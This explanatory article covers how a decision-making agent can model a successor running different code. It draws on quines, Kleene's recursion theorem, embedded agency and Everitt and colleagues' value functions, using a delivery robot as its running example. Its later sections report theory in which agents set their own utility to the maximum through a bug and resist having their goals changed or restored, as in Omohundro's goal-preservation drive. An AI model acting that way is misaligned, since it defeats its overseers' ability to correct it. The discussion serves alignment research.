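# How a decision-making program can model a future self that runs different code

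## Agents as programs that can refer to themselves

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents also plan, which means they pick today's action partly for what it lets them do tomorrow. To plan this way, an agent must predict its own later choices. This prediction is usually easy to overlook, because the same program will make both today's choice and tomorrow's. It becomes a separate problem when one of the agent's actions can change that program. Decision theorists, logicians and philosophers have worked on versions of this problem, as have researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies what rational choice means for an agent that is itself part of the world.

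Take a delivery robot whose control program has this shape:

```
repeat every day:
    action  = decide(history)
    percept = carry_out(action)
    add action and percept to history
```

The *decide function* takes in what the agent has observed and returns an action. The robot can deliver parcels, recharge its battery, or call `install(new_code)`, which overwrites `decide` with `new_code`. To compare that last option with a day's deliveries, `decide` has to assign a value to a run of days in which `new_code` returns every action and the old function never runs again. The old function must assign this value because it is the only one available when the choice is made. The case is not very far-fetched. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its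 code.

### Histories, policies and expected utility

Everitt and colleagues take their vocabulary from general reinforcement learning, a mathematical theory of agents that act and learn step by step. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a *percept*, whatever the agent senses at that step. A *history* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, which is empty before the first action.

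A *policy* is an endless table that assigns an action to every possible history, including those that never occur. The decide function is the finite piece of text that computes this table. One row of the robot's table might read "recharged on Monday, battery came up half full: make the short round".

The agent also has a *utility function*, a rule for scoring outcomes. Everitt and colleagues give each step a score between 0 and 1, which may depend on the whole history up to that step. They add up the scores after multiplying the second by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 at every step adds up to 10, and the steps from the fifty-first onward contribute at most about 0.05 to the total. A planner therefore loses little if it stops looking ahead at some distant step.

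Finally, the agent needs a belief, which takes a history and a next action and returns a probability for each possible percept. The *expected utility* of a plan is its average total score, with each course of events weighted by its probability under that belief.

### Planning as a recursion

Write h for the history, a for an action, e for a percept, π for the policy, ρ for the belief and u for the score of a step. Everitt and colleagues define two values that refer to each other:

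```
Q(h, a) = Σ over e of  ρ(e | h, a) × ( u(h a e) + γ × V(h a e) )
V(h)    = Q(h, π(h))
```

Q is the value of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. V is the value of following the policy from now on. To work out Q today, the planner needs V tomorrow, which is Q at whatever action the policy picks tomorrow, which needs V the day after. If there are only two steps, and the history starts empty, the recursion unrolls into one formula:

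```
value of a1 = Σ over e1 of  ρ(e1 | a1) ×
              ( u(a1 e1) + γ × Σ over e2 of  ρ(e2 | a1 e1 a2) × u(a1 e1 a2 e2) )

where a2 = π(a1 e1)
```

Some invented numbers for the robot show how the last line can change its decision. Delivering at once scores 0.6 and runs the battery flat, so tomorrow scores 0. Recharging scores 0 today, and the battery comes up full with probability 0.8 and half full with probability 0.2. One possible policy sends the robot on a long round, worth 1, when the battery is full, and on a short round, worth 0.5, when it is half full. Under this policy, recharging is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81, which beats 0.6. If one row of the policy changes so that the robot makes the short round even on a full battery, recharging is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and delivering at once is better. The decision changes only because the forecast of tomorrow's choice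 does, since the battery, the parcels and the scores stay the same.

A planner searching for the best policy normally fills in a2 by assuming that tomorrow's choice will be the best one available, so it replaces π in the formula with a maximum. This works as long as the function that chooses tomorrow maximises the same quantity. After `install(new_code)`, a2 will be whatever `new_code` returns, which may not maximise that quantity.

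### How a program can contain its own description

One way for `decide` to forecast its own choice tomorrow is to run itself on an imagined history. It needs its own text to do this, which seems to be an obstacle because a program that contained a full quotation of itself would also have to contain a quotation of that quotation, and so on without end, making it infinitely long.

The argument fails, because a program can work out part of its own text instead of storing it. The simplest demonstration is a *quine*, a program that takes no input and prints its own source text. There is a version in English in the course notes *Recursion Theorem*: "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes", followed by that same sentence in quotation marks. Anyone who obeys the instruction writes down the whole text, instruction and quotation together, although the quotation covers only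 half of it. In the programming language Python a quine fits into 41 characters:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The quoted string is a template with a hole marked `%r`. The final instruction fills the hole with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result.

A planner has to do more with its text than print it. The result that allows this is the *recursion theorem*, which the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, states it for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Let T be any program with two inputs, the first of which is meant to be the text of a program. Then there is a program R with one input such that, for every x,

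```
R(x) = T(text of R, x)
```

and a mechanical procedure turns T into R. In practice, a programmer may write any program as if the language had an instruction that fetches the program's own text. Hadzilacos calls this instruction GetSelf.

His example is the factorial. T is a program that takes the text of a program M and a number x. It returns 1 if x is 0, and otherwise runs M on x − 1 and multiplies the result by x. T does not compute factorials on its own. If M always returns 3, for example, T returns 3x for any x above 0. By the theorem, there is a program R that runs T on R's own text and x, so R computes x factorial.

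Hadzilacos builds R out of finite parts. It is easy to write a program that only outputs a fixed string, and to join two programs so that the output of one becomes the input of the other. He uses these two techniques to make a program B. Given the text of any program M, B writes the text of a longer program that outputs M's text and then runs M on it. The quine is A followed by B, where A only outputs the text of B. When the quine runs, A passes B's text to B, and B writes the text of a program that outputs B's text and then runs B on it. That program is A followed by B, which is the quine itself. To get the full theorem, he attaches T to the end. A now outputs the text of "B, then T", B expands this into the text of the whole program, and T receives that text along with x.

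No part of R contains a quotation of itself. A contains a quotation of B and T, and B reconstructs A from the string that A outputs. Self-description therefore adds roughly the length of one quotation of the rest of the program.

*Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) also gives a one-line proof in the notation of recursion theory. Let S(p, y) be the text of the program obtained by fixing y as the first input of program p. Let e be a program that, on inputs t and x, computes T(S(t, t), x), and let R be S(e, e). Then running R on x is the same as running e on e and x, which gives T(S(e, e), x) = T(R, x). Moschovakis reports the logician Leo Harrington's summary of the theorem, which is that if you need a program's own code number when writing it, you can have it.

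In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case pictures a robot that faces a mirror and copies its own program from the reflection onto a board. Because the copy is outside the robot, there is no infinite regress of copies within copies. The robot can then use the copy in any way an algorithm can.

`decide` can fetch its own text and run it on "recharged, battery full" to obtain a2, but that run may never finish. The factorial program halts because each call to itself uses a smaller number. A decide function that plans two days ahead by running itself with one day left can halt for the same reason, but one that runs itself on the same question it is answering will call itself forever. The future self's code is easier to obtain when the action is `install(new_code)`, because the action contains it.

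### Agents outside and inside their world

The formulas above treat the agent as separate from the world, connected to it only by the actions it sends out and the percepts it receives. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this picture dualistic and illustrate it with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head. Because he isn't in the game, he never has to think about himself, and no combination of buttons can change how he thinks.

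AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is an Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It models its own later choices only by assuming that it will maximise expected reward in the same way at each future step, so it cannot represent a change to its own program. It also cannot find itself among the environments it considers, because they are computable and it is not.

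Emmy, the other character in *Embedded Agency*, is an *embedded agent*, meaning that she is part of the world she models and that events in that world can change her. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an agent: it has no clean input and output channels, it is smaller than its world, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. They warn against treating these features as separate complications, because they are connected. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts, and a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear where her outputs end. The robot whose actions include `install` is also an embedded agent.

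Being inside the world makes even ordinary choice harder to describe. The simplest model of choice takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. Alexei has such a function, the game, but Emmy has only one world, in which she will take one action. In the edition of the essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Demski and Garrabrant add a problem for agents that can read their own code. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a given piece of code returns on a given input. An ideal reasoner that follows this theory and knows its source code should therefore be certain of its action before taking it. Every other action then has probability 0, and the usual formula for what would follow from it divides zero by zero.

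Size is another difficulty. The forum edition of *Embedded Agency* says, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." One reader objected that many fractals contain exact miniatures of themselves. Another replied that this needs infinitely many points, and real computers have finite memory. The reply seems right, but quines show that an agent can still contain its own source code, with room to spare if its memory is much larger than the code. It can't store an item-by-item record of its entire state, code and memory together, alongside whatever else its memory has to hold.

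### Löb's theorem

Formal theories can refer to themselves much as programs can. Once every sentence and every proof has a code number, a theory about numbers can express the claim "P is provable in this theory". *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, concerns claims of this kind. It holds for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and for suitable theories that extend it. If the theory proves "if P is provable here, then P", it already proves P. With □P for "P is provable here", the theorem reads:

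```
□(□P → P) → □P
```

Roughly, a theory can prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only when it can already prove P. This makes it difficult for one program to rely on the proofs of another program that reasons the same way.

### What a forecast of a successor has to settle

A *self-modification* is an action that changes which program will make later choices. The *successor* is the program that makes those choices, even if it is the present program. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that plans far ahead must model how it will act in the future and have some trust in its future goals and reasoning. For the robot deciding whether to run `install(new_code)`, it helps to split this requirement into three questions.

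The successor's action is whatever `new_code` outputs for a given history. This is a fact about the code and doesn't involve scores or goals, though it may be slow or impossible to compute.

Even a complete record of what the robot will do over the next year would not determine how the present program should score its successor's actions. Suppose `new_code` comes with a utility function that gives the highest score for standing still. If the robot then stands still all year, the new function gives the year a perfect score, but the old function gives it a low one because the robot made no deliveries.

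One agent *trusts* another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The present program can trust its successor without predicting each of its actions, just as a chess player may happily hand a game over to a stronger player without being able to name the next move. Predicting the successor's actions is also not enough for trust, since `decide` might predict every action of a `new_code` that steers the robot into a canal.

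## What counts as running a different program

Suppose the robot's `decide` multiplies probabilities by scores using repeated addition, and `new_code` is the same text except that a table of precomputed products replaces that routine. The source code is different, but the policy is the same because every history still leads to the same action. Everitt and colleagues mention such rewrites, which save computing time and leave behaviour essentially unchanged, as a reason not to build a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. It may be hard to write a penalty that exempts useful rewrites but applies to all others.

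Even here, the policy stays the same only if the robot has time to finish its calculation. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes a model by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a program gets a fixed amount of computing time at each step, and a default action is taken if it has not reached an answer. If a robot in that model would still be adding when its time ran out, the lookup table changes its behaviour.

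### Code, policy, goals and beliefs

The present program can also hand over to one that scores outcomes the same way but chooses differently, as when a patch forces the short round on a full battery. In Everitt and colleagues' model of such changes, every action has two parts: something to do in the world, and the name of the policy that will choose next. An agent that wants to stay unchanged names its current policy. The model uses names because there are too many policies for each to be an action itself. A policy assigns an action to every history, so if every policy were an action, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. Program texts can serve as names, but then some policies have no name.

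In the paper's other model, the agent picks its next utility function, and the policy follows from that. The example is a chess program that finds a bug in the text interface it plays through. The bug lets it submit, instead of a move, a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. All moves then have equal utility, so the new utility function doesn't determine which policy the program follows. A utility function can also change without changing the policy. If somebody halves all of the delivery robot's scores, the value of every plan halves but the ranking of plans stays the same.

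Everitt and colleagues also point out that, where no self-modification is possible, every policy is optimal for some utility function. One such function assigns maximum utility when the latest action agrees with the policy and zero otherwise. We therefore can't determine what the robot is trying to achieve just by watching it for a year.

A program can change its beliefs without becoming a different program. When the robot sees the charger fail three times and becomes less confident that it will work, its belief function stays the same and only the input history has grown. `new_code` might contain a different belief function. In the earlier example, recharging is worth 0.45 + 0.45p, where p is the chance of a full battery, and delivering at once is worth 0.6, so recharging wins as long as p is above one third. Code that lowers p from 0.8 to 0.5 changes the belief function, but the robot still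 recharges. Code that lowers p to 0.3 makes recharging worth 0.585, so the robot delivers at once.

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, start with another way an agent can come to believe something false. In the real world, an agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can alter it. If someone changes "battery full" to "battery half full" in the robot's log, the robot makes the short round. Its code is intact, but it has looked up the wrong row of its policy.

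| Change to the robot | Source code | Policy | Utility function | Belief function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table replaces multiplication | new | same | same | same |
| Every score halved | new | same | new | same |
| Short round forced on a full battery | new | new | same | same |
| Chance of a full battery cut to 0.3 | new | new | same | new |
| Log entry edited | same | same | same | same |

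### Learning and replacement

A program that learns can behave differently next month while still running the same program. Q-learning, a standard method, is an example. It keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and moves that estimate towards the results it gets. Suppose a Q-learner is at a fork in the road, with estimates of 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right. For simplicity, suppose also that it ignores later days, always picks the action with the highest estimate, and moves an estimate halfway to each new score. It goes left, finds the road closed and scores 0. The estimate for left falls to 0.25, so next time it goes right.

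The table from states to actions has changed, since "fork" used to lead to "left" and now leads to "right". The policy, which is a table from histories to actions, has not. It contained these rows before the learner took its first step:

```
nothing yet            ->  left
went left, scored 0    ->  right
went left, scored 1    ->  left
```

For this reason Everitt and colleagues do not count Q-learning as self-modification. If `decide` is a Q-learner, it can correctly predict what it will do tomorrow by running its own code on the longer history.

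Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, built small grid worlds in which this forecast fails. One cell contains whisky, and stepping on it sets the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent then acts at random most of the time. The environment makes this change directly, not through the Q-learning rule. When Miles added a cell of coffee that set the rate back to 0.05, Q-learning learned to drink the coffee and avoid the whisky, because whisky doesn't change its value estimates. Miles then added soap, which erases those estimates. Q-learning did not score well there, because the soap also erased whatever it had learned about soap.

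The harder case is a learner that edits its own learning rule. Suppose it starts in January and, every Sunday, tests ten variants of the rule on its recorded history and adopts the best. By spring it runs a rule that nobody wrote. But if the January program includes the Sunday search, that program and the history determine the spring rule. The January program is then still running, and a single table from histories to actions describes it throughout. Someone else could call the current rule the program and treat the search as something the program does to itself. Under that description, the program replaces itself every week. Miles's formal model does not distinguish between the two descriptions, because each "brain" in it returns an action and the brain for the next step, whether the new brain differs by one estimate or by a whole algorithm.

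A similar ambiguity appears in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026). A language model agent normally runs inside a fixed program, the harness, which determines what text the model receives at each turn. O'Connor's agents write the harness themselves and may write a new one every turn. He proves that a model can install any computable harness in this way, and he notes that anything the model writes could also have been the fixed program. According to O'Connor, his design differs in which entity is responsible for the program.

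If we define a program by its history-to-action table, hardly any change counts as replacement. The robot's `install(new_code)` is itself an entry in the history, so an outsider could draw up one long table covering the days before and after it. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by making the choice of next policy a separate part of each action. The simplest way for `decide` to forecast its later behavior is to run its own text on the longer history. For forecasting, it matters whether this gives the right answer, so we can count a change as learning if it does and as replacement otherwise. By this test, the self-editing learner is one program if the text it runs includes the Sunday search, and a series of programs if it runs only the current rule.

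### Three tests of sameness

The strictest way to compare two programs is to compare their texts. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines a survival agent that scores 1 at each step where its code equals the original code, and 0 otherwise. This agent would score 0 if its code were replaced by the lookup table, or even if the only change were a corrected spelling mistake in a comment.

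The most lenient test compares only outward behaviour, and counts two programs as the same if they return the same action for every history. The lookup table passes this test if the environment waits as long as the table needs to return an action.

Between these lies step-by-step simulation, where each internal state of one program has a counterpart in the other and the two move in lockstep. O'Connor defines a relation of this kind, which he calls an *embedding*, for machines built around a language model. Such a machine has a set of states, a function p that gives the text the model receives in each state, and a function h that takes a state and the model's reply c and gives the next state. To embed a machine with functions p′ and h′ in a machine with functions p and h, one needs a map e that gives every state x of the embedded machine its own stand-in e(x), such that

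```
p(e(x))    = p′(x)
h(e(x), c) = e(h′(x, c))
```

The first line means that the model receives the same text from a state and from its stand-in. The second means that taking a step and then looking up the stand-in gives the same result as looking up the stand-in and then taking a step. It follows, by induction on the replies, that after any finite series of replies both runs have halted, both are stuck in an endless computation, or both present the model with the same text. O'Connor concludes that the model cannot distinguish a machine from its embedded copy.

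The converse fails. His counterexample uses two machines that never leave the state they start in. One has two states that display "red" and one that displays "blue", and the other has one red state and two blue ones. From outside, every state of either machine looks like some state of the other. Yet neither machine embeds in the other, because an embedding must match each state to a different state of the same color, and each machine has two states of a color for which the other has only one.

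This example depends on the requirement that different states have different stand-ins, which, as O'Connor remarks, the proof of indistinguishability doesn't use. A less artificial example is a pair of robots that are identical except that one has a counter that goes up every day and that the rest of its code never reads. The two robots always behave alike. Suppose each is simplified as far as possible, so that the robot without a counter has a single state that leads back to itself. That state has no possible stand-in among the counting robot's states, because each of those leads to a new one. The idle counter therefore passes the behaviour test and fails the step test. The lookup table passes both if a step is a whole day's decision, but fails the step test if a step is a single processor instruction.

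Sameness of behaviour is usually enough for predicting actions, unless the world reacts to the code itself. Orseau and Ring note that once the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. In such a world, respelling a comment in the code could change the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues rule out part of this trouble by assuming *modification independence*, which means that the world's responses and the agent's scores do not depend on self-modifications as such. The step test matters when more changes are coming, because a later patch might read the idle counter, and then two robots that had always behaved alike would behave differently.

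### Worlds that can rewrite the agent

In all of this the agent has mostly chosen its own successor. Ring and Orseau let the world have the last word. Their agent's code is stored in the environment, although an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs it. At each step the agent submits an action together with a proposal for its next code, and the environment returns an observation o and the code c that will actually run. The agent values an action like this:

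```
value(h, a) = Σ over o and c of
              ρ(o, c | h, a) × ( weight × u(h′) + value(h′, c(h′)) )
```

Here h′ is the history extended by the action, the observation and the new code, and the weight is how much the agent cares about that step. The important term is c(h′), the next action the returned code would take. The ordinary planner used its own policy or a maximum over actions in its place.

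Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal, since the environment can overwrite them with code that no longer pursues their utility. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. Once the survival agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never takes action 0 again, so it cannot learn whether the action is still dangerous. Oddly, because identity here depends only on the text of the code, the agent's score returns to 1 as soon as its code is restored, and a past deletion does not lower its present score.

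An agent can also act this way without having survival as its goal. Ring and Orseau consider a reward-seeking agent that can set its own reward signal to the maximum, in a setting where the only other program that could replace it always sets the signal to 0. They argue that this agent's best policy is the same as the survival agent's, because once the reward is always at its maximum, the agent only has to plan for remaining the program that keeps it there. The setting is very simple, and their argument for the wider lesson is informal.

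Running the agent on an outside device is still a privilege that no real machine has. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* the environment does the computing too. Write p1 for the initial program, and p2, p3 and so on for whatever the environment makes of it. Then

```
V(p1 … pt) = Σ over next of  ρ(next | p1 … pt) ×
             ( weight × u(p1 … pt next) + V(p1 … pt next) )
```

The formula contains no action and no maximum. The only choice comes before the program starts, when someone picks the initial program with the highest value among those below a certain length. Orseau and Ring interpret this limit as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. They conclude that only whatever sets the initial program makes a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

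It is unclear what "itself" could mean for such an agent. Orseau and Ring picture the environment as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules, and the initial program as a small square of cells. The utility function might return 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives somewhere. The heart may drift out of the original square, and the line between agent and environment may blur or vanish after the first step. They suggest that p2 and its successors might be no more than a window, the part of the world that the utility function takes as input, which can be as large as the whole world. They leave the question "Who is the agent?" open. "Itself" could refer to the initial program, its causal descendants, or the pattern that earns the score, which are all the same in the robot until somebody runs `install`.

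The framework also doesn't explain how `decide` should predict, from the inside, what `new_code` will do. An embedded agent that works out the consequences of its actions changes the world by doing so, which makes the calculation self-referential. Orseau and Ring avoid this by defining a good program from the outside. They score every possible initial program and take the best, which will handle self-reference to the extent that its environment rewards doing so.

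### What joins one moment to the next

A program can abandon its own plan even when its code hasn't changed. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, mention planners that always look a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose the robot considers only today and tomorrow. Delivering on Tuesday scores 0.6 and leaves a flat battery for Wednesday, while recharging on Tuesday scores 0 and makes Wednesday worth 1. On Monday the robot ignores Wednesday's score, so it plans to deliver on Tuesday. On Tuesday the same code includes Wednesday's score, so the robot recharges instead.

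The disagreement here is between two *agent-moments*. An agent-moment is the deciding program at a single choice, together with the history, beliefs and utility function it uses there. An *agent-over-time* is a series of agent-moments that belong together as one agent. The tests of sameness don't explain what makes them belong together. Suppose `new_code` finds shorter delivery rounds. Its text, internal steps and behaviour are all new, so it fails every test, yet it is the sort of successor the robot should welcome.

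Continuity of purpose is a better test in this case. On this view, an agent is a collection of decisions that serve shared ends, and a successor is the same agent if its decisions still serve those ends. The better route-finder is therefore the same agent, but code that makes the robot stand still is not, even if it differs from the old code by a single line.

On this view, though, it is hard to determine when two programs share a purpose. Their behaviour can't settle it, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. Reading the code may not settle it either, because, as Orseau and Ring remark, the utility function that picks out the best initial program need not appear anywhere in that program. Shared purpose is also not sufficient, since two robots from the same production line may have the goal of getting exactly the same parcels delivered and still be two robots. The successor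 must also descend from its predecessor in the right way, and defining "the right way" raises most of the original question again.

The rival view treats the successor as one more artefact that the agent builds, like a parcel locker or a ramp. The agent predicts what the successor will do and decides whether it likes the result. Miles's own algorithm, just-copy-it, comes close to this. When the agent meets a cell that would modify it, it makes a restricted copy of itself, sends the copy in, and records the copy's rewards for a fixed time. The agent accepts the modification only if the copy did better than the agent had been doing. In Miles's grid worlds this kept the agent away from the soap, and nearly always from the whisky. In one run the copy that drank the whisky did well by luck, so the original drank it too. The agent also kept turning down a camera that would have let it see further,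 because the extra detail made its table of estimates too big to learn within the trial. Miles also had to give the agent a good deal of help, including a sensor for modifying cells and an action that makes copies.

The agent can't rely on watching a copy when the change is new every time or its effects take years, so it has to reason about the artefact. Unlike a ramp, a successor also reasons, perhaps about successors of its own. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) introduces work on an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment, and warns that such an agent may run into problems of self-reference. The work it introduces, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), describes a need for balance. If the agent's way of reasoning about successors is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and may approve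 obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent can't approve even obviously good ones.

The artefact view is still the better starting point for a forecast, because it assumes nothing about the successor, and calling the successor "me" doesn't remove the problems of self-reference. By working out what `new_code` will do, the robot might discover that it continues the robot's purpose. If the robot assumes this at the outset, it skips the check it needed to make before running `install`.

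## Whose choices and whose goals a forecast uses

Suppose `decide` has worked out that `new_code` will stand still all day. To compare that day with a day of deliveries, the robot has to turn this prediction into a number. Once an action can replace the program, the formulas for expected utility don't specify which program picks the later actions in the calculation or which utility function scores them. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to specify both. Depending on which one they use, otherwise identical robots can refuse a patch, be indifferent to it or rush to install it.

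### Choosing a successor by name

Each action in the model pairs something to do in the world, w, with the name, p, of the policy that chooses the next action. The robot's initial policy therefore chooses only the first action. The policy named in that action chooses the second, including the name of the policy that chooses the third.

There are always more policies than names, so some policies have no name. If there are N names, there are at least N histories. With two or more actions available after each history, there are at least 2^N policies, which is more than N even when N is infinite.

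Any list of names leaves out some policy. For each name p, take the one-day history in which the robot delivered a parcel, named p and saw an empty street. Define a policy d that recharges after this history if the policy called p would deliver, and delivers otherwise. Then d differs from every named policy on at least one history, so d has no name on the list.

An agent could not switch to the best policy if that policy had no name, but Everitt and colleagues show that a designer can always add one. The designer first finds the best policy over world actions alone, and then introduces a new name, p*, for the policy that takes those actions and always names p* as its successor.

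The same trick shows that, in this model, self-modification never raises the highest value an agent can reach, provided that the world and the scores don't depend on the modifications themselves. This assumption is called modification independence. When one policy replaces another day after day, the chain as a whole still produces a single table from what has happened in the world to what the robot does next. One policy that never changes could follow that table and achieve exactly the same value.

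### Three value functions

Write h′ for the history h followed by the action a and the percept e, and V[π](h) for the value of letting π choose after h. The three evaluations are then:

```
V[π](h) = Q(h, π(h))

ignorant:    Q(h, a) = Σ over e of ρ(e | h, a) × ( u_now(h′)  + γ × V[π_now](h′)  )
realistic:   Q(h, a) = Σ over e of ρ(e | h, a) × ( u_now(h′)  + γ × V[π_next](h′) )
hedonistic:  Q(h, a) = Σ over e of ρ(e | h, a) × ( u_next(h′) + γ × V[π_now](h′)  )
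```

π_now and u_now are the evaluating agent's policy and utility function, and they stay fixed throughout the recursion. The action a sets π_next and u_next.

Ignorant and realistic evaluation differ only in the last term. *Ignorant evaluation* assumes that the present policy will choose all later actions, even after the robot has replaced it. *Realistic evaluation* assumes that each later action will be chosen by the policy in place at that time, but still scores the result with the present utility function. Naive and sophisticated planners in the theory of choice over time differ in a similar way. *Hedonistic evaluation* differs from ignorant evaluation in the first term, because it scores each step with the utility function that the agent will have after that step.

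A fourth combination uses the future utility function and lets the successor choose. Everitt and colleagues count it as a variant of hedonistic evaluation because their main result about hedonistic agents also holds for it.

Ignorant evaluation can arise in ordinary designs. An agent built on the assumption that its actions affect only the outside world will normally use it. AIXI, for example, assumes that it will keep maximising at every future step.

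### A patch that makes the robot idle

Now suppose the robot has two days and does not discount future points. On day 1 it can install a patch, and no action that day earns points. On day 2 its present program would deliver, which earns 8 points under the present utility function, while the patched program would idle, which earns 0.

Under ignorant evaluation, the robot evaluates installing the patch as if its present program would still deliver on day 2. Installing and declining are then both worth 8, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. Realistic evaluation gives 0 for installing and 8 for declining.

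To illustrate hedonistic evaluation, suppose the patch also includes a utility function that scores every day at 10, whatever happens. This function scores both the day of installation and the day after, so installing is worth 20, compared with 8 for not installing.

Suppose next that installing the patch itself earns points by the present utility function.

| Evaluation | Decline | Install, unpaid | Install for 2 points | Install for 9 points |
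|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Hedonistic | 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The ignorant robot installs the idler for 2 points because it expects to collect them and still deliver as usual. The realistic robot refuses the same offer. If it is unsure whether the patched program will deliver, it should accept only when 2 + 8p is more than 8, where p is the probability of delivery, so p has to be above 0.75. How the robot could learn p is a separate problem, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what its modifications do.

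If installing the idler earns 9 points, even the realistic robot installs it, and this is the right choice by the robot's own utility function. This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because giving points for installation breaks modification independence. If the robot earned the points through a world action instead, such as driving to the depot, it could drive there, collect them and name its present policy as its successor. It has to give up the deliveries only because the points depend on installing the patch.

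### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each evaluation, assuming infinitely many steps and an agent that can make any modification at any time. Theorem 14 covers hedonistic agents. Each step scores between 0 and 1, so no plan can total more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. A plan that installs a utility function returning 1 in all circumstances, and keeps installing it, scores 1 at every step and so reaches this maximum, whatever actions the agent takes in the world. The chess program that finds the bug in its text interface and sets its own utility to 1 is following such a plan, and it can then make any chess moves without lowering its score.

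A hedonistic agent's later behavior is less certain. Everitt and colleagues worry most that it will care only about surviving to enjoy its new scores, and so resist anyone who might restore the old function. They also allow that it might not care whether anyone switches it off, and they leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

Theorem 15 generalises the tie of 8 to 8. When two plans differ only in the successor chosen at one point, their world actions are the same, so by modification independence their percept probabilities and scores are equal. The ignorant calculation then uses the same policy for all later choices in both plans. If that policy's choices don't depend on modifications either, the two plans have equal value, and the tie-breaking rule determines whether the robot installs the idler.

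The name "ignorant" is slightly misleading for some of these agents. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have a world model that correctly represents self-modification and still use the ignorant value function. The robot might install the patch even though its world model correctly predicts that patched robots stand still.

For realistic agents, Theorem 16 starts from an initial policy that is optimal by realistic evaluation. It concludes that every later policy the agent switches to will also choose optimally by the *first* utility function, whatever percepts arrive. The proof goes one step at a time:

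1. Suppose the policy in charge today chooses optimally by the original utility function.
2. Suppose it names a successor that will choose badly after some percept, say a road closure.
3. Compare this with taking the same world action today but naming the original policy instead. Today's score and the chances of each percept stay the same. The original policy does at least as well after every percept, and strictly better after a road closure.
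4. The agent's belief gives every percept some chance of occurring, so naming the original policy has a strictly higher expected value. Today's choice was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the first step.

By this argument, today's policy can only name a successor that also chooses optimally tomorrow, and the same argument then applies to tomorrow's policy.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the same quantity that a realistic agent maximises, and they admit that its good performance is therefore "nearly tautological". The theorem also extends the guarantee to an unlimited chain of successors, even though the original program may run for only one step. The robot may still modify itself, for example by replacing its multiplication routine with a lookup table or swapping one optimal route for another.

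The theorem also covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. Suppose the robot's successor contains a line that makes it drive into the canal on Tuesday if it played in traffic on Monday. No policy in the chain would ever play in traffic, so the line doesn't lower expected utility and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Everitt and colleagues remark that such flaws should never affect what the agent does. That seems right for an agent that always carries out the action it chooses. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, a history that the model treats as impossible may still occur, so its designers should include the slip in the percepts, where the theorem does offer protection.

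### The argument for goal preservation

These theorems make precise an older, informal argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) lists goal preservation among the tendencies he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. An agent's goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also work towards it, so the agent has a reason to protect the goal from change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) restates the argument and describes a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

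The chess robot uses realistic evaluation. It predicts what its successor will play and counts only the chess. A robot that used ignorant evaluation would expect to go on playing chess as before, so it would see nothing to resist. A hedonistic robot would consider how much utility its new self would record, and might welcome a game that was easier to win. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that the drive arises only if the agent anticipates the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function. Intelligence does not seem to guarantee the second condition.

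The informal argument allows for exceptions. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a very poor system might agree to promote a marketer's products for money, and that a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. The delivery robot would likewise accept a patch that halves its deliveries if its owner would otherwise scrap it, because accepting is worth 4 and refusing is worth 0.

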